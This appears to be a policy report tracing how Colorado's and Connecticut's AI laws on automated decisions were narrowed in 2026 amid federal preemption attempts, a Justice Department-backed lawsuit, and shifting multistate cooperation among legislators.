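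### Too heavy or too weak

In Hyperdimensional, Ball objected mainly to the bills' cost. Using estimates for the EU act as a rough guide, Ball argued that even the low end was too much for modest benefits. Consumer protection and civil rights laws already applied to discrimination by software, so the bills mostly added paperwork meant to prevent it.

Ball's examples support this unevenly. One, a newspaper survey of police departments, found eight false arrests due to flawed facial recognition, across thousands of arrests. Police work is a poor test of these bills, since Colorado's legislators had dropped criminal justice from theirs. Another was hospital software that recommended less care for Black patients because it had learned from records of past spending. Colorado's law covered health care, and an assessment before use might have caught the error. Ball replied that existing law can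 remedy such cases once someone discovers them, which is true, but patients are harmed in the meantime.

Consumer groups, by contrast, attacked the bills as too weak. According to R Street's published extract, they objected that the bills waived their requirements where there was "sufficient human review", so one employee approving a machine's output without checking it might be enough. They also complained that the bills weakened individuals' right to sue. Suppose the Denver retailer's manager approves every ranking the hiring tool produces without reading the applications. Under a broad exemption for human review, the retailer could say that a person had made the decisions, and a rejected applicant might have no way to dispute that in court.

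Colorado's "substantial factor" test met the first objection better than most, but its law did not let individuals sue. No redraft could have satisfied both camps, but the pressure on FPF came mainly from free-market groups, including R Street and the Mercatus Center.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Its supporters tried several ways to achieve it between May 2025 and September 2026, and each attempt put a different set of state laws at risk.

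| Date | Proposal or action | State laws affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, for ten years | Senate removed it, 99-1 |
| November 2025 | Addition to the annual defence bill | State AI laws generally | Republicans dropped it |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Laws in conflict with federal AI policy, with Colorado's as the named example | Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado |
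| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Sponsors reworked it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Fewer than the June draft | Referred to House committees |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | State AI laws | Still in negotiation when reported |

The moratorium began in the House Commerce Committee. Because it covered automated decisions as well as AI models, it would have suspended Colorado's law before that law took effect, along with any copies that other states passed. Raw Story's *'Reject this'* reported that Cruz reworded the Senate version to apply to states that wanted federal broadband money, which allowed it to stay in the budget bill. The Senate voted 99-1 in July to remove the moratorium.

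Governor Polis had backed the moratorium, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes. The moratorium would have stopped Colorado, the one state with a high-risk framework law, from enforcing that law. His support was consistent with his complaint about a state-by-state patchwork when he signed the law. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, opposed the moratorium.

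In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the defence bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) quoted Trump's message of support, in which he complained of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and of states that put diversity ideology into AI models. This attempt failed too. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

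Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December directed federal agencies to challenge conflicting state laws and created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to do so in court. The attorney general formally established the task force on 9 January 2026. *Colorado's AI Reset* (Priebe and Riley, 2026) quotes the order's claim that Colorado's law would force AI systems to give "false results" to avoid any "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The last phrase repeats language from Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which several of the group's bills shared.

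Whether the complaint is fair depends on the tool. If a hiring tool marks down women because it learned from biased hiring records, correcting it would make its scores more accurate. If a score predicts job performance but also disadvantages older applicants, a cautious company might distort it to avoid liability. Colorado's law required reasonable care against unlawful discrimination, not equal results, so the order overstated what the law compelled, though the incentive the order described could still exist.

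### The lawsuit against Colorado

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado in federal court on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department filed its own complaint in support on 24 April, in what Priebe and Riley call the task force's first visible action. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) summarises the department's claims: the required disclosures were compelled speech, the rules on discrimination forced companies to take account of race and sex, and compliance was too burdensome.

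Three days later a magistrate judge halted enforcement at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general. The judge did not rule that the law was unconstitutional. xAI agreed to postpone its main motion until Colorado adopted final rules for the law or for a replacement. In return, the attorney general agreed not to enforce the law or investigate violations until 14 days after the court ruled on that motion.

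The legislature replaced the law in May, before the court had tested any of the claims. Priebe and Riley conclude that business pressure and the governor's policy group mainly determined the new text, while the federal action influenced how fast legislators moved and strengthened the case for a narrower law. The dates support this conclusion, since Polis had invited changes in 2024 and his group published its draft three weeks before xAI sued.

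### Congress in 2026

The next House proposal was much narrower than the moratorium. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model but not laws on use or deployment. Trahan's office named the laws it had in mind, including a California law on disclosing training data and the California, New York and Illinois safety laws for frontier models (the most powerful ones).

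Under this draft, the Denver retailer's duties as a deployer would probably have survived. It was less clear whether the duties of the company that built its hiring tool would, because a duty to prevent discrimination can affect how a developer trains a model. Opponents focused on developers' duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* quotes a letter in which state lawmakers warned that the draft would override laws against developing AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

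Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases reported that they had narrowed the preemption provision and that Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new version. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

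By September, Senate negotiators had a different draft. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections concerned electricity costs.

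Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will control them from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible. It would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat as a chance for lighter rules than many of the new members want.

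### Did the group's bills provoke preemption?

Cruz's actions are some of the best evidence that they did. He attacked the Virginia, Texas and Colorado measures five weeks before the House committee took up the moratorium, and then led the effort in the Senate. Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) described Capriglione's bill as central to a debate on AI policy that Cruz was driving. The executive order is stronger evidence, because in it the president named the law that Rodriguez had drafted with Maroney and objected to its central idea.

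Most of the reasons backers gave were broader. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Privacy Daily that a "hodgepodge" of state rules was bad for interstate commerce. Cruz had said he wanted to follow the model of the internet tax moratorium that President Clinton signed in 1998, which had nothing to do with algorithmic discrimination. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* appealed to innovation, competition and national security. Trump also cited the race with China. His example of "Woke AI" was a Black George Washington, which concerns image generators, not the hiring and lending tools these bills covered.

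High-risk framework bills were also a small share of the AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. Congress would probably have faced a preemption proposal that year even if the working group had never met, but the proposal's supporters would have lacked their clearest example of a state law they disliked.

That example mattered less in 2026, when the House sponsors turned to frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) called the rules on those models the most important part of the June draft for many companies. The state laws that Trahan's office listed dealt with training data, watermarks and catastrophic risks. The proposal spared laws on deployment, so bills like Colorado's can't have been the main reason for it.

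### Who organised the resistance

Ball had predicted that preemption would become harder if the group's bills passed, because members of Congress would be reluctant to take power from their own states. Almost none of the bills passed, and preemption still failed in the Senate by 98 votes, so the opposition must have had mostly other causes.

Members of the working group tried to organise some of the opposition to the moratorium. In May 2025 Hester told Privacy Daily that they were preparing an open letter against it and that she was contacting Republicans who had signed the December letter. Kristen Gonzalez, another member of the steering committee, cited the December letter in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* as evidence that states were already acting. The Massachusetts Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet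 and Cybersecurity (2025) also wrote to the state's members of Congress to oppose the moratorium. Its Senate chair, Michael Moore, had signed the December letter.

Advocacy organisations, rather than the working group, organised the largest appeal from state lawmakers that summer, a June letter with 260 signatories, of whom 130 were Republicans and 129 Democrats. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* credits five organisations, including Common Sense, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The letter's two lead signatories were Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat who had signed the working group's letter, and Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican who had not.

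The December letter had 62 signatories, so at least 198 of the 260 people on the June list had not signed it. Some of those 198 may have belonged to the working group, since most of its members' names were private. But the group's public supporters made up less than a quarter of the June list, and the list's even split between the parties was probably what made it persuasive to a Republican Senate.

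Two later letters show a similar pattern. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised a letter from more than 290 state lawmakers, which MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* described as bipartisan. It also publicised the June 2026 letter against the House draft, which had signatories from 42 states. Moore led the June letter with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican who had not signed the working group's letter.

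State attorneys general separately opposed federal preemption. Forty of them, including Republicans such as Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti, opposed the moratorium, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. Their national association, NAAG (2025), recorded 36 against the November attempt. Attorneys general enforce consumer protection law whether or not their legislatures have passed an AI bill, so they had reason to resist preemption without prompting from the working group.

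## What remained in state law and in cooperation between states

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI never applied to any company. In May 2026, less than seven weeks before its delayed start, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions. Later that month, Connecticut enacted the AI bill that Maroney had pursued for three years, though by then its rules on consequential decisions covered only employment. Both states kept the duty to tell people when software is used to help judge them, but dropped the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination.

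### Colorado's replacement law

Rodriguez, by then the Senate majority leader, introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34-1 and the House 57-6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. Even Brianna Titone, who had withdrawn from the 2025 delay bill in protest, co-sponsored it. Rodriguez told CBS News that his first law had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

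The table sets the two Colorado laws beside the employment rules in Connecticut's SB 5.

| | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, SB 26-189 | Connecticut, SB 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Eight areas | Seven areas (legal services dropped) | Employment only |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required | – | – |
| Risk management programme | Required | – | – |
| Impact assessment | At least yearly | – | – |
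| Notice before the decision | Required | Required, but a public notice is enough | Required in writing |
| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons | Description of the decision and the tool's role, within 30 days | – |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, on request | – |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable | – |
| Start | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 | Tools deployed from 1 October 2027 |

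Crowell & Moring's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) lists "four new operational duties" in the replacement: notice, disclosure after an adverse decision, correction of data, and human review. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) already included a version of all four, along with duties to manage risk. The four duties now make up most of the law. Developers must still give deployers documentation, but they no longer have to describe in it how they tested a tool for discrimination.

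The threshold for coverage changed too. Previously, it was enough that a tool could alter the outcome. Now the tool must be more than a minor factor and actually affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The Denver retailer's hiring tool would probably meet both tests, but the new one makes it easier for the retailer to argue that a particular score made no difference.

Suppose the retailer rejects an applicant after the tool gives her a low score. The tool has wrongly recorded that she has no degree, and it also scores women lower because it was trained on old hiring records. If the 2024 law had taken effect, the retailer's yearly impact assessment might have revealed the bias against women. The applicant would have received the principal reasons for her rejection, including how much the tool contributed, and could have corrected the record of her degree and appealed.

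The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not require anyone to check whether a tool is biased. A woman whose application is scored by a tool that rates women lower sees a notice on the application page. If she is rejected, she gets a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it within 30 days. She can also ask for the tool's name and the categories and sources of the personal data it used. She can correct the record of her degree but not her score, because the right to correction does not cover predictions and scores. She would not learn from any of this that the tool scores women lower in general.

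She can also ask a person to reconsider. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not default to the tool's output. These requirements guard against rubber-stamping better than the 2024 law did. However, the retailer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The earlier condition was technical feasibility, which was easy to meet because a person can nearly always read a job application. A retailer that rejects thousands of people a month could now argue that rereading their applications costs too much.

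How much she learns from the written explanation will depend on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado Senate Democrats, 2026) includes a statement that people in her position "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". The law guarantees less, because it no longer requires the principal reasons for the decision.

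She could not sue under either law, but she could bring a claim under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law. In such a case, SB 26-189 divides fault between the retailer and the software company according to each one's share, and it voids contract clauses that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. A software company therefore has a financial reason to test for bias even without a duty to do so. This is probably weaker protection than the old duty, because someone first has to discover the bias and then win the case.

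Health care lost more protections than hiring did. Hospitals and other organizations covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the act, except when they make employment decisions or decide who gets financial assistance. The act would mostly not cover software that recommends less care for Black patients, one of Ball's examples in the earlier debate.

Enforcement will start small. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. When Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) described the law that spring, xAI's lawsuit could still have delayed the January start.

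### What Connecticut enacted

Connecticut's House passed SB 5 by 131-17 on 1 May 2026, after two years of not voting on Maroney's bills. The Senate had approved it 32-4 ten days earlier, as International Business Times UK reported. Lamont announced on 2 June that he had signed it.

This time the bill included measures that Governor Lamont wanted. According to Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*, Maroney limited his discrimination rules to the workplace, worked with Lamont's office, and added parts of two bills that Lamont had requested, one on AI and one on social media. SB 5 also provides for one of Lamont's priorities, a regulatory sandbox in which companies can test products under lighter rules. Maroney dropped a requirement that employers explain adverse decisions in a "high-level statement" because, he said, the governor's office had asked for its removal.

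The rules left for hiring mainly require notice. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires an employer to tell an applicant in writing, before the decision, the tool's trade name and purpose, the categories and sources of personal data it will use, and how it will assess them. If the retailer moved from Denver to Hartford, the applicant would learn more before the decision than she would from Colorado's posted notice, but SB 5 would give her nothing after a rejection. The duty applies to employers that "deploy" a tool on or after 1 October 2027. Because the act defines "deploy" as putting a tool into use, a company might argue that a tool it was already running is exempt.

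A small part of the old duty of care remains in a change to the state's employment discrimination law. Using an automated tool is not a defence to a complaint, but the state's commission or a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. In 2025 Maroney talked of turning his discrimination provisions from a mandate into an incentive, and this change comes close to that.

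Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) points out that Connecticut's law does not require risk assessments or address "algorithmic discrimination". Colorado's law no longer uses that term either. President Trump's executive order had attacked the concept, which may have made both legislatures more cautious, but Lamont and Polis had objected to the earlier bills well before the order.

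Lamont's argument had changed. In 2025 he worried about a patchwork of state laws. In *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026), he said that states could no longer wait for Washington, though he was talking about social media and children. The trade group NetChoice now made his earlier argument, warning that SB 5 would add to "an unsustainable patchwork" and that Connecticut should wait for a federal framework. Maroney replied that the bill was mostly about disclosure and that many of its requirements came from existing law.

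The two senators' bills still shared wording. Colorado's law covers technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output", and then lists predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings and scores. Connecticut's definition uses almost the same phrase and the same list in the same order. Both laws also limit a developer's duties to tools that it marketed, configured or licensed for such decisions. The wording is too similar to be a coincidence, but it is unclear from the dates who borrowed from whom. Connecticut's Senate voted before Rodriguez introduced his bill, but Polis's policy group had published a Colorado draft in March. Either way, the two states' texts were still converging a year after the working group lost its convenor.

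### Chatbots, children and frontier models

Most of SB 5 does not concern consequential decisions. *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes six sets of duties for companies. One covers hiring tools, and the other five cover AI subscriptions, companion chatbots, labels on synthetic media, social media feeds for minors, and whistleblowers at companies that build frontier models.

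The chatbot rules are much more specific than anything in the high-risk framework bills. An operator must have a protocol for detecting when a user expresses a risk of suicide and must refer that user to help. For users under 18, it must take measures to prevent romantic or sexual exchanges and manipulative techniques, such as feigning loneliness when a child tries to leave. If a minor could mistake the chatbot for a person, the operator must display a constant notice or repeat one every hour.

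Other states were taking up the same subjects. California and Maine had passed chatbot laws in 2025, and Connecticut joined at least three other states, California, Minnesota and New York, in requiring health warnings on social media. Such laws are probably easier to pass than a general framework because the harm is easy to describe and the sponsor does not have to define what counts as a substantial factor in decisions across seven or eight industries.

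Another idea from 2026 was independent verification, in which outside bodies check whether a company's AI meets set standards. SB 5 creates a pilot programme for it, and Virginia's HB 797 orders a study. Virginia's legislature had passed Maldonado's full framework only a year earlier. The study is a much smaller step and places no duties on a company that uses a hiring tool.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate frontier models, are meant to prevent catastrophes rather than unfair decisions about individuals. SB 53 followed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Neither law came from the framework that Maroney and Rodriguez wrote. A sponsor's signature on the working group's December 2024 letter would not show otherwise, because the letter's shared principles concerned privacy, consequential decisions and human oversight.

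Connecticut's SB 5 borrowed its thresholds for catastrophic risk and for which developers it covers from California's SB 53. It protects employees who report a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for such a company. In July 2026, Looney, Duff and Maroney (2026) urged Connecticut's next legislature to follow New York, California and Illinois with stricter safety requirements for AI developers.

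### Where lawmakers met after FPF left

Maroney said in April 2025 that the working group was "on pause", as Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025) reported. Some members were still cooperating in May, when Hester was preparing the letter against the moratorium. There is no public sign that regular meetings resumed.

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy scheduled the first session of its new State AI Policy Forum for 26 September 2025. In *The State AI Policy Forum*, Kshirsagar (2025) described it as a neutral place for state legislators and their staff to learn about AI, with a focus on "knowledge building rather than outcomes". Sessions are by invitation only and follow the Chatham House Rule. A steering committee of legislators, whom the announcement did not name, guides the choice of topics, and Princeton was recruiting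 a council of academic advisers.

Accounts differ on whether the Princeton forum is the working group under another name. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reported that Princeton took over the convening from FPF and that Maroney leads a steering committee that keeps the work going. It also dated the first session a day earlier than Princeton did. Kshirsagar called the forum "inaugural" and did not present it as a continuation. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* called it "a new multi-state legislative group" meant to give legislators a fresh start. Princeton's description deserves more weight, so the forum is best regarded as a new body with a similar design, though some of the same people may well attend.

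The forum chooses which legislators to invite, whereas any state legislator could join the working group. Its host is a university rather than a think tank. Its stated aim is less new than it seems, because FPF had described the working group in similar terms, and two of the group's leaders still drafted a bill together. The forum's rules would not stop its members from doing the same.

Some cooperation has become partisan. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) described a group on the messaging app Signal in which Democratic legislators compare notes on AI bills. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California said it helps them check whether lobbyists are telling everyone the same thing. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, said that leading on AI in a statehouse can be "a very isolating experience" and that the chat made it less intimidating. Because the chat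 is private, outsiders have much less to examine than they did with the working group.

Several other bodies overlap with the working group's old role without continuing it. Maroney became vice chair of an AI task force at the National Conference of State Legislatures, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Sen. James Maroney, on the challenge of passing AI regulation*. Titone belongs to Future Caucus' *National Task Force on State AI Policy*, a group of younger lawmakers from both parties. In November 2025, Utah's Republican attorney general and North Carolina's Democratic attorney general announced a task force with OpenAI and Microsoft to develop "basic safeguards", according to Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025). Maroney also co-chairs the Connecticut legislature's Artificial Intelligence Working Group, which first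 met around the start of September 2026. That group advises only Connecticut, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut’s AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026).

The bipartisan governors' group announced in October 2026 is another separate effort. The working group's steering committee never included governors, whose objections had stopped its leaders' bills in Connecticut and Virginia.
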